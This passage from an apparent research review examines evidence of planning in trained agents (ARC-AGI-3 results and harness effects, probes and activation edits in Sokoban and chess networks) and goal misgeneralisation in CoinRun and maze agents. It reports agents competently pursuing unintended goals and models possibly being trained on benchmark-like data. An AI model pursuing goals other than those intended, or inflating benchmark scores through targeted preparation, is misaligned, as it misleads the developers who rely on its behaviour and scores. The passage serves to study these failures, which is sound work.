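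This is better evidence than the correlation, but it suggests that agents benefit from practice at ignoring distractions, which is not the same as practice at planning. Liu and colleagues did not vary planning complexity, because it is hard to change without changing the task. The correlation is therefore the only evidence for the effect of planning complexity, the property most relevant to this topic.

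Another experiment prevented the agent from writing out its reasoning before each action, in both training and testing. After ALFWorld training, the second agent succeeded in WebShop 30.5% of the time with written reasoning and 1.0% without it. The first agent's success rate in ALFWorld was slightly higher without reasoning (77% versus 73%). The agent seemed to need computation at the moment of action mainly when its surroundings changed, as Zhao's planner did in unfamiliar grids.

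The effect was not universal, since agents trained in WebShop did better at Sokoban without written reasoning. Written reasoning also isn't necessarily planning, because an agent may use it to interpret an unfamiliar screen or find the right command.

### ARC-AGI-3 and games without instructions

Xi et al. and Liu et al. used small models so that they could control the training. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests much more capable models on unfamiliar games, but outsiders know little about how those models were trained. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys, an undo button and a command that selects a cell, and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

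Each new game keeps the same format but changes the rules, so it is a test of the third degree. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help little. To check for novelty, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The set includes 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones, which are harder and deliberately different.

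Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

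The scoring depends on efficiency, in line with Chollet's definition of intelligence. For each completed level, the score is

(h / a)²,

where h is a baseline number of actions from people who completed the level, and a is the number the agent took. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. Exploration uses up actions too, so an agent that tries everything will score poorly even if it eventually wins.

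When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory. These scores are not perfectly comparable over time because the standard prompt has changed and now explicitly invites the model to carry notes forward (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*).

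An agent can score a few per cent without planning. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning entry scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, then explored in the hope of finding a solution. That method would be unlikely to match Astra's efficiency. With OpenAI's memory management, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

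### What the harness contributes

A harness is the software that connects a model to a game and determines what the model sees at each turn and remembers from earlier ones. OpenAI found that ARC Prize's standard harness kept the model's past moves and brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 frames.

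OpenAI's harness kept the model's private reasoning and summarised old material when space ran out. These two changes raised the score of the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize later tested Astra with and without these changes on private games and also found a large gap. Reasoning effort in the table sets how much the model thinks before it responds.

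| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both columns come from the same model, so a difference in trained weights can't explain the gap. Astra could work out the games but often failed to retain what it had learned when it had to rely on its own notes. With good memory, even the lowest setting scored 34 points higher than the highest setting in the standard harness. This is strong evidence of in-context adaptation, because performance depended heavily on what the model could retain from earlier moves.

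In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, possibly because a model set to reason privately puts less of its thinking into the notes that survive. ARC Prize argues that a future general intelligence should cope with the standard harness, and using the same harness for every company's models makes comparisons fairer. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol used a different harness for each model.

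Memory management is general, but a harness can also contain human knowledge about particular games, in which case part of the planning competence comes from its designers. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The Duke researchers had developed the harness using three other public games, and its benefit carried over to only one of these two.

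Astra's notes contain some signs of planning. In one game, it wrote down which mechanisms to lengthen or shorten, by how much and in what order. As with SIMA 2's written reasoning, researchers would have to alter the notes to find out whether its later moves depended on them.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and model the guards' patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Choosing moves this way is decision-time planning, although the search ran in a program outside the network. This is a selected example, and Astra had programming tools that the human testers did not.

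### Could the models have trained on similar games?

Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising them, but developers could still generate thousands of similar games for training, which would be a way of "buying" skill in Chollet's sense. Such games suit reinforcement learning because a program can check whether the player has won. A model trained this way might then succeed on the private games by interpolating between the training games.

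The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened, by accident or design, with its two earlier benchmarks. Their puzzles use numbers to stand for colours. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt did not mention the colour code or name the benchmark. The foundation concluded that its puzzles were well represented in the model's training data.

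For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tries to discount scores that come from preparing specifically for the benchmark. But it cannot detect such preparation from gameplay alone, and its account of Astra's results does not cover the model's training data. Astra's efficiency doesn't rule out such preparation either, because a model that had practised on hundreds of similar games would have a good idea of what to try first, unlike the human testers, who were new to the games.

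Entrants in the ARC-AGI-3 competition build systems specifically for the benchmark, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%. Because a system designed for this kind of game can score highly on private examples of it, a high score does not show that an agent would plan equally well in a different kind of environment. The games are also predictable and have fixed goals, unlike many real tasks.

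A developer could test the effect of such preparation by training two copies of a model with reinforcement learning, one with grid games among its environments and one without, and evaluating both on the private set. If the copy trained without grid games did nearly as well, its competence must have come from the original model or from training in other kinds of environment. The developer could tell which by also evaluating the original model on the private set.

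## Evidence of planning inside trained networks

A score can't show whether an agent searched for its moves or followed well-chosen habits, but its network's activations may. Activations are the numbers a network computes for a particular input. If the agent in the six-cell maze plans, some of its activations at START should reflect the whole route it is about to take, and a researcher should be able to make it go the other way by editing them. Researchers have tried both reading and editing activations in networks that play Sokoban and chess.

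### A Sokoban agent without a planner

*An investigation of model-free planning* introduced a network called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), which has no explicit world model and no built-in search. Its memory has the same layout as the Sokoban board, and each layer of the network stores a list of 32 numbers for every square. A layer updates each square's numbers using those of its neighbours. The standard version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move:

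sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ)

Here, s is the memory, i encodes the current board, and f is one pass through the three layers. Every pass uses the same weights, so the network could in principle learn a procedure that extends a plan a little at a time.

Guez and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), on 900,000 levels of the puzzle game Sokoban with four boxes each. After a billion steps, it solved 99% of unseen levels. An agent with a built-in model for predicting future states solved 84%, and a network whose structure imitates a planning algorithm solved 56%.

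They then held the trained agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while its network kept running. On harder levels, the extra time raised the success rate by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, did not improve. Extra time would not help an agent that only looks up stored responses, but it might help a network whose memory takes several steps to settle, even if that network does not plan.

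### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC network on 8-by-8 boards until it solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They guessed that it might plan using two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

To find out whether the network stores these facts, they used linear probes. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations without changing the network itself. For each value k, the probe multiplies the 32 numbers g stored for a square by 32 weights of its own, wₖ, and adds up the results:

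lₖ = wₖ · g

The probe then predicts the value with the highest total. Bush and colleagues recorded the activations over 3,000 episodes and labelled each square with what the agent went on to do there. They trained the probes on these labels and tested them on 1,000 further episodes. A probe with only 160 weights can't do much planning itself, so accurate predictions must come mainly from information already in the network.

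Most squares in most levels have the label "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers computed a score for each of the five values,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and gave the five equal weight in the average. P is the share of the probe's predictions of a value that are correct, and R is the share of true cases it finds.

Probes that read the middle layer had an average F1 of 0.93 for box pushes and 0.86 for the agent's movements. Probes that read only the contents of the square on the board scored about 0.25 and 0.23. When the middle-layer probes also read the eight surrounding squares, their score for box pushes rose only to 0.95, so the network seems to store its plan for each square at that square's position in its memory.

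Probing can also provide evidence against a hypothesis. Bush and colleagues trained much larger probes on the agent's whole memory to predict its action one to ten steps ahead, and these did only slightly better than probes trained on the board. The plan therefore seems to consist of directions tied to locations on the board more than a numbered list of moves.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) reports similar results on difficult levels that an agent can't solve by greedily pushing each box to a target. A probe predicted the directions of box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

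### Changing the plan

Probes can find information that the network never uses, which is the standard objection to them. Researchers test whether the network uses the information by editing the activations that the probe reads and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes to match the edit.

Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They made two edits, both by adding the probe's weights to the activations:

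g′ = g + wₖ

At every step, the researchers added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route, until the agent stepped onto it. In a second set of levels, they made the corresponding edits to the route the agent would push a box along. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

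| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits also sometimes diverted the agent, though their success varied widely from one set of weights to another. The probe's weights worked much better at every layer.

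Adding "left" to the activations might simply make the agent go left, without involving a plan. Another of Bush and colleagues' experiments is harder to explain this way. It used levels in which a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target earns an immediate reward but blocks the way to another box at the far end. The agent failed all 200 of these levels by default but solved most of them when it had thinking time.

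The researchers then withheld the thinking time and edited the second layer to indicate that the agent would later step into the entrance. The edit contained no instruction about the box, yet it often led the agent to push the box out of the way and solve the level. So changing one part of the plan altered another part that conflicted with it, as we would expect if the network uses these activations to plan.

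Taufeeque and colleagues tested edits on ordinary difficult levels. For a probe with weights p, they changed the activations h to

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖².

The edit raises the probe's output to a chosen level α if it is below that level, and otherwise leaves the activations unchanged. The table shows how well each probe predicted the future and how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended.

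| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average effect of edits | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent's moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

For box pushes, the best-case figure counts an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions works. Taufeeque and colleagues added this measure because the agent tended to resist edits that would push a box into an obvious dead end. That is a fair reason, but the measure is also more lenient than one that tests a single direction.

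The probe for the next box predicted reasonably well, but editing what it read almost never had the intended effect, which illustrates why the objection to probes matters. The low figure for the agent's own moves seems to contradict Bush and colleagues, whose edits to the agent's route nearly always worked. But those edits also marked the whole short route as "never". Without that part, success fell sharply for the agent's route and less for the box's route. Both sets of results therefore fit the idea that the network plans mainly in terms of boxes and works out the agent's movements from there.

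### Does the network search?

The two groups disagree about how the plan arises. By Bush and colleagues' definition, an agent plans only if it evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. Their evidence that the network does this comes mainly from watching the decoded arrows develop in hand-made levels. In some examples, the arrows first mark a short route for a box, then switch to a longer one because the agent couldn't get behind the box to push it. In others, they first lead two boxes to the same target, then redirect one of them. The arrows grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often along several routes at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel form of bidirectional search, which looks for a path from both ends.

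In levels like the ones described above, the agent solved at least half without thinking time when the corridor had length 2, but needed three extra thinking steps to do so when it had length 14. Longer corridors should take more time if the plan has to extend backward from the far end before it affects the first move.

Taufeeque and colleagues define search more strictly, as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They saw the network revise its plans, but they found no representation of a plan's value and no mechanism for comparing plans. Thinking time also wasn't most useful on the levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine the most positions. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense. It may instead improve a single plan step by step using learned heuristics.

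*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that, in many cases, one of the 32 numbers the network stores for a square directly represents the tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later in the level. The paper also describes small sets of weights that build plans by extending the paths encoded this way, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, along with a form of backtracking. This is closer to Bush and colleagues' account, because a procedure that extends partial routes and abandons bad ones achieves much of what search does, even if it never compares the values of two complete plans.

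The agent also seems to have learned to give itself time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in circles before making an irreversible push, although every step carries a small penalty. The decoded plan changes 60% faster while the agent is circling than at other times. When the researchers penalized standing still less than moving, the agent spent more of the delay time standing still, but the total delay time stayed the same.

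### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with tree search. Without the search, its network is a reactive policy by design. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues investigated whether the network still looks ahead to later moves internally.

They chose tactical puzzles with a single best line of play, in which the first move is hard to judge without considering what follows. Their main causal test, activation patching, works as follows:

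1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability p of the correct first move.
2. Run it on a different position and save the activations.
3. Run the puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square with those saved from the other position.
4. Measure how far the log-odds of the correct move, log[p / (1 − p)], have fallen.

For example, if the probability p drops from 0.8 to 0.5, the log-odds fall from about 1.4 to 0. Repeating the test for other squares shows which ones the network's choice depends on most. The squares where later moves of the solution would land had unusually large effects, so information about those squares influences the choice of the first move. Jenner and colleagues supported this result by disabling attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between squares.

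*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work of Jenner and colleagues and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The network uses similar internal mechanisms at different distances, but how it looks ahead depends strongly on the position. Cruz also found evidence that it considers several possible sequences of moves. Jenner and colleagues had examined only one line of play, so their results could not show whether the network compares alternatives.

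Jenner and colleagues selected positions that seemed to require look-ahead, so these findings don't show how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game. They also acknowledge that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

Look-ahead may also operate without determining the final move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails in these puzzles or works normally until something else overrides it. The paper's subtitle, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead", points to the second explanation. In an unfamiliar position, a network might therefore look ahead successfully and still make the move its learned priors favour. A test of transfer would have to show that the planning mechanism still operates and that it still controls the agent's choices.

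### Altered levels and changed rules

The Sokoban researchers tested their networks on several kinds of level that did not appear in training.

| Change from training | Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More boxes | Up to seven boxes instead of four | Success fell by 3.5% with seven boxes | Guez and colleagues |
| More boxes, with the plan decoded | Five examples with five or six boxes | Plans still connected boxes to targets | Bush and colleagues |
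| No agent on the board | Five examples | Plans formed, but in some levels they later vanished | Bush and colleagues |
| A wall appears during the level | Five examples | The plan changed to a new route in all five | Bush and colleagues |
| A wall disappears during the level | Five examples | The plan switched to the better route in three | Bush and colleagues |
| A larger board | A 13-by-17 level instead of 10-by-10 | Solved, after a change to the output layers | Taufeeque and colleagues |

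The test with more boxes gives the best quantitative evidence. A smaller DRC with one layer and one pass per move lost 18.5% with seven boxes, so the extra layers and passes seem to matter more when there are more boxes. A planner that joins boxes to targets could use the same procedure for additional boxes.

The network formed routes from boxes to targets even in levels without an agent, where no action can have any effect and which it never encountered in training. This suggests a procedure that runs whenever boxes and targets are present. Bush and colleagues can't explain why some of these plans later disappeared. For the levels where a wall disappears, they suggest that the network sometimes did not use the new shortcut because it treats certain routes as finished. These are individual examples in hand-made levels, so they show what the network can do but not how reliably.

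DRC applies the same weights at every square, so its memory can expand to fit a larger board, but its final layers accept only the original size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with probes that read the next action from the memory. The part of the network that holds the plan could then guide the agent on the larger level without being trained further.

Most of these changes belong to the first degree of novelty. The moving walls are slightly more novel because walls never move in training, but a push still moves a box by one square. Neither Guez and colleagues nor Bush and colleagues report a test in which pushing works differently, and neither group transferred a trained network from one game to another.

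Trained networks may have difficulty planning under new rules. AlphaZero's search is separate from the rules of the game, so its designers could in principle replace one and keep the other. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes the DRC's weights as extending a route from square to square, so they seem to combine the method of planning with knowledge of how boxes move. If a pushed box slid across ice to the next wall, those weights would probably mark a route that the box couldn't follow. Researchers could check this by decoding the plan on an icy board. They could then fine-tune the network and see whether it learns to plan there faster than a new network does.

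This kind of planning has appeared in other settings, which is the main evidence that it is not specific to one game. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a ResNet, a network with 24 successive blocks and no memory. Its plans for boxes became clearer up to about the tenth block, and its plans for the agent's movements up to about the sixteenth. They also trained a separate DRC agent on Mini PacMan. Their original probe for the agent's movements found little there, but a version limited to the next 16 steps worked better. The decoded paths often led to a nearby pill or an edible ghost, whereas the Sokoban plans usually ran to the end of the level. The Mini PacMan results are preliminary because the researchers read the plans but did not edit them.

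Reinforcement learning can apparently produce internal planning in more than one game, but researchers tested each network in the same game where it learned to plan. Bush and colleagues think the Sokoban agent learned a method especially suited to Sokoban, where boxes and targets are obvious places to start searching from both ends. They regard this as an advantage of letting agents learn their own planning algorithms. It may be a disadvantage for transfer, since a method that relies on such starting points may not work in a game that lacks them.

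The evidence is also hard to extend because researchers have to guess what a network plans with before they can train a probe. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists criteria for emergent planning that closely match the Sokoban findings. Some, such as predicting consequences over several steps and revising an inferior plan, would apply to almost any agent. Others are specific to DRC's memory layers or to boxes and targets. If a probe finds no plan in a new environment, the agent may have stopped planning, or it may be planning in terms nobody has thought to look for. The first attempt in Mini PacMan shows how easily researchers could confuse the two.

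## Which goal an agent pursues in a new environment

An agent can keep its skills in a new environment but use them for a goal other than the one its designers meant the reward to teach. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, imagine an agent that is meant to seek doors but might seek red objects instead.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, contrast this with a loss of skill, using a single agent in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles. The agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changed every episode. During training, a guide that knew the order often accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, so its skill had not carried over. When they replaced the guide with one that visited the spheres in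 the wrong order, the agent followed it competently around the obstacles and incurred repeated penalties. It did far worse than an agent acting at random, although it could observe the penalties and its training reward had been correct.

### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. Their best-known case uses CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall. In the test levels, it could be anywhere the agent could reach.

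The trained agent still avoided the hazards and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Moving the coin changes only the layout, which is the first degree of novelty, so an agent can pursue the wrong goal even when its skills barely need to transfer.

An agent that runs to the end of a level will touch some coins by accident, so the share of coins it collects is misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent ran straight past coins, and its small advantage may only mean that it was better at staying alive. Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment, with ten training runs, and found that scores barely changed when they made the coin invisible. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent unable to see it would have,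 so the coin may have attracted the agent a little.

Other environments produced different mistakes. The first three in the table come from Langosco and colleagues and the last from Shah and colleagues.

| Environment | Training | Test | Behaviour at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, first version | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze, second version | A yellow line is the target | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
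| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys; only opening chests earns a reward | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |
| Monster Gridworld | Episodes of 25 steps, with monsters nearly always present | Episodes of 200 steps | Kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, and so got fewer apples |

In the second maze, the training reward does not determine whether the agent should prefer the gem or the line, so the agent's choice is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines. In Monster Gridworld, training did distinguish between the two objects, because apples earned a reward and shields never did. But an agent that nearly always preferred shields could still score well in a short episode.

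Shah and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would be enough for it to do the task well, and its behaviour fits some other goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes one result as goal misgeneralisation that does not meet this definition. The agent was trained on a small grid with the goal square always in the top right corner and lava always in the same place, and it got stuck when either was moved. It seems to have learned one route, and it did not competently reach any other goal.

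*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states formally why a correct reward is not enough to ensure that an agent learns the intended goal. Suppose two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but require different behaviour somewhere else. If all we know about the training method is that it produces a capable agent that does its best on the training reward, the agent may have either goal. This proves that the agent could have the wrong goal, but not how likely that is. The experiments don't establish the likelihood either, because Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure.

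### Varying the coin's position

A little variation in the coin's position during training can greatly affect which goal the agent pursues. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it in the test. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

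Langosco and colleagues trained the maze agent with the cheese placed at random within a region in the top right of the maze, and gradually enlarged the region. The agent got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This surprised them, because heading for the corner no longer led reliably to the cheese.

The original CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 levels, which was enough variety for it to learn to handle new terrain but not to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. The variety that builds planning competence may therefore do nothing to correct an agent's goal. Designers have to vary the features that distinguish the intended goal from its substitutes, and they may not know those features in advance.

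Even when the training set includes levels where pursuing the wrong goal reduces reward, they may be too rare to change which goal the agent learns. Suppose an agent with the wrong goal loses its full reward of 1 in 2% of levels and nothing in the others. Its average loss is 0.02, so the wrong goal can persist if training stops once average reward is within 0.05 of the best possible. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) analyses an alternative that judges an agent by its regret, the gap between its reward and the best achievable, in the level where that gap is largest. By this standard, the same agent has a regret of 1, however rare such levels are.

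The paper proves that an agent can learn the wrong goal if training approximately maximises average reward, but not if it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In its grid worlds, agents trained on randomly generated levels misgeneralised. Current methods that use regret to select levels were more robust, though they did not always find the policy the theory calls for. The guarantee holds only if levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one are available to select, so it doesn't cover a feature that nobody thought to vary.

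### Predicting an agent's goals from its training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use the sequence of tasks an agent trained on to predict what it will pursue. Their agents moved around newly generated 8-by-8 mazes and received a reward of 1 for reaching a target object and −0.1 for every other step. The 12 possible targets were crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings, each in black, red or blue.

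They trained one agent on each target for 3 million steps. They then trained a separate copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black targets for another 3 million steps. This gave 12 single-stage and 96 two-stage agents, or 108 in all. For the modelling, they added agents whose training mazes also contained a distractor (an object that earned no reward), which brought the total to 298.

During testing, each maze contained two objects. The researchers added one new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent attempted 100 mazes per pair, and the researchers recorded which object, if either, it reached first within 200 steps.

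They summarised these choices with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Each object has a value V for a given agent, and the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

If object A scores 400 points higher than object B, the agent should choose A about 91% of the time. No set of scores could fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Excluding near ties, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, although training had never required them to choose between most of these objects.

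Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly preferred red objects.

Earlier training also left lasting preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still sought blue objects and diamonds. When the two targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and left a weaker preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such targets could therefore change the final preferences considerably, but order had no strong effect when the targets shared no feature.

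Brown and Young's model explains these patterns by treating an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. During training, the target's value rises until it reaches a fixed level, and the increase is shared among its features. In the full model, a matrix S sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. If φ lists the target's features and w holds the model's internal variables, the target's value is φ · Sw. Training to convergence changes w to

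w′ = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ,

where 1/τ is the level at which the value stops rising.

Suppose the values of all features start at 0, grow equally fast and don't affect one another, and that training raises a target's total value to 2. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1 because it is red, so training on it adds only 1 more, split equally between red and cross. Red ends at 1.5, diamond at 1 and cross at 0.5. In the opposite order, cross ends at 1 and diamond at 0.5. If the targets are a blue diamond and a red cross, they share no features, so each starts at 0 and all four features end at 1 in either order.

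The fitted model used 57 parameters for all 298 agents and identified the preferred object in 87.71% of clear comparisons. This fell to 79.03% when the researchers recalculated preferences using only episodes that ended at an object. Both percentages come from the data used to fit the model, but its error was only slightly higher for agents left out of the fitting.

A version that used only the last training stage scored 77.28% on the first measure, so earlier training matters. A version given both stages but not their order scored 87.10%, so order adds little on average. When fitted only to single-stage agents, the full model still predicted the two-stage agents' choices much better than chance. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of mismatch that Pruthi and colleagues used, was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities.

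Brown and Young trained each agent only once. This is a concern because Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the random seed alone can change such preferences. They trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the maze with the yellow line. The agents had learned to detect the target through one of the image's colour channels, and the choice of channel was arbitrary. Averages over Brown and Young's many agents should be fairly reliable, but a prediction for one agent may not hold if that agent is retrained. Brown and Young's results also come from one network design, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze.

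### A wrong goal or a habit

The CoinRun agent may have a stable but wrong goal, such as reaching the end of the level, and work out how to get there. Or it may have a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles, which looks like a goal because the levels run from left to right. Both would produce the same behaviour in an ordinary level, but not in one where the only way to the end begins with a long walk to the left.

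Psychologists face a similar problem with animals. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes the standard test, in which a rat learns to press a lever for food, eats until it is full, and then gets the lever again but no food. The rat should stop pressing if it was doing so for the food, and continue if pressing has become a habit. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) adds a second test, which changes whether the action still leads to the outcome.

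*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a version of the outcome-devaluation test for trained agents. The experimenter trains one copy of the agent briefly and another for a long time, then makes the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it no longer has value. The agent gets no feedback during the final test, so it cannot learn from it.

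This is hard to apply to the CoinRun agent. Its weights were frozen at test and it received no information about rewards, so it couldn't learn that an outcome had lost its value. The experimenter also has to know which outcome the agent is pursuing. The agent keeps running when the coin is invisible, which shows that it isn't pursuing the coin, but it could still be trying to reach the end of the level. Similarly, the agent that followed the misleading guide kept following even though it could observe its penalties, which might reflect a habit of following or a stable goal of staying with the guide.

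Nor would passing the test prove that an agent plans. *Predictive representations* notes that a successor representation could explain the early animal results as well as a world model could. This is a stored table M(s, s′) of how much time the agent expects to spend in each state s′ after starting from s, counting later visits for less. The value of a state is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summed over s′.

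An agent with a successor representation computes the value of a state from R, the reward in each state, and M, the future visits it expects to make to each state. If food becomes worthless, its R drops to zero and the values of all the states that lead to it fall at once, without any search. But if a gate closes, M is out of date and the agent still heads for the gate. Changing how an outcome can be reached is therefore a better test of planning than changing what the outcome is worth.

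The existing experiments cover only some of the possible tests.

| Test | Expected of a goal | Expected of a habit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on the usual route | The agent gets past | It may get past if it has practised | CoinRun agents get past |
| A way beyond the supposed destination | It stops or comes back | It keeps going | Langosco and colleagues' agent kept going |
| A detour away from the destination | It takes the detour | It pushes towards the destination | Maze agents find their way, in mazes of a familiar kind |
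| New means, such as rewired controls or a shortcut | It changes its actions once it knows | It repeats the old ones | Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Brown and Young report a test |

For the second test, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. The critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin used to be. Whether a coin was visible barely affected these values. The agent therefore behaved as if its goal were to move right, even though the critic's estimates were highest near the wall.

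The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. That description fits the critic's estimates, but "keep going right" fits the agent's movements better. The agent could still have the goal of getting as far right as possible, but a habit of moving right explains the result just as well and requires less of the network.

The maze results are harder to explain as a learned tendency to move in one direction. Langosco and colleagues generated mazes with only one route between any two points, so reaching the top right corner often means moving away from it first. Their agent did this in new mazes, and Brown and Young's agents did the same when walls blocked the way to an object. But all of these agents had trained in a great many mazes, so they could have learned a reactive policy of taking the turns that usually lead towards a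 target.

In Keys and Chests, the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. This suggests a reactive attraction to keys, because a planner with an accurate model of the game would have predicted that it couldn't reach them.

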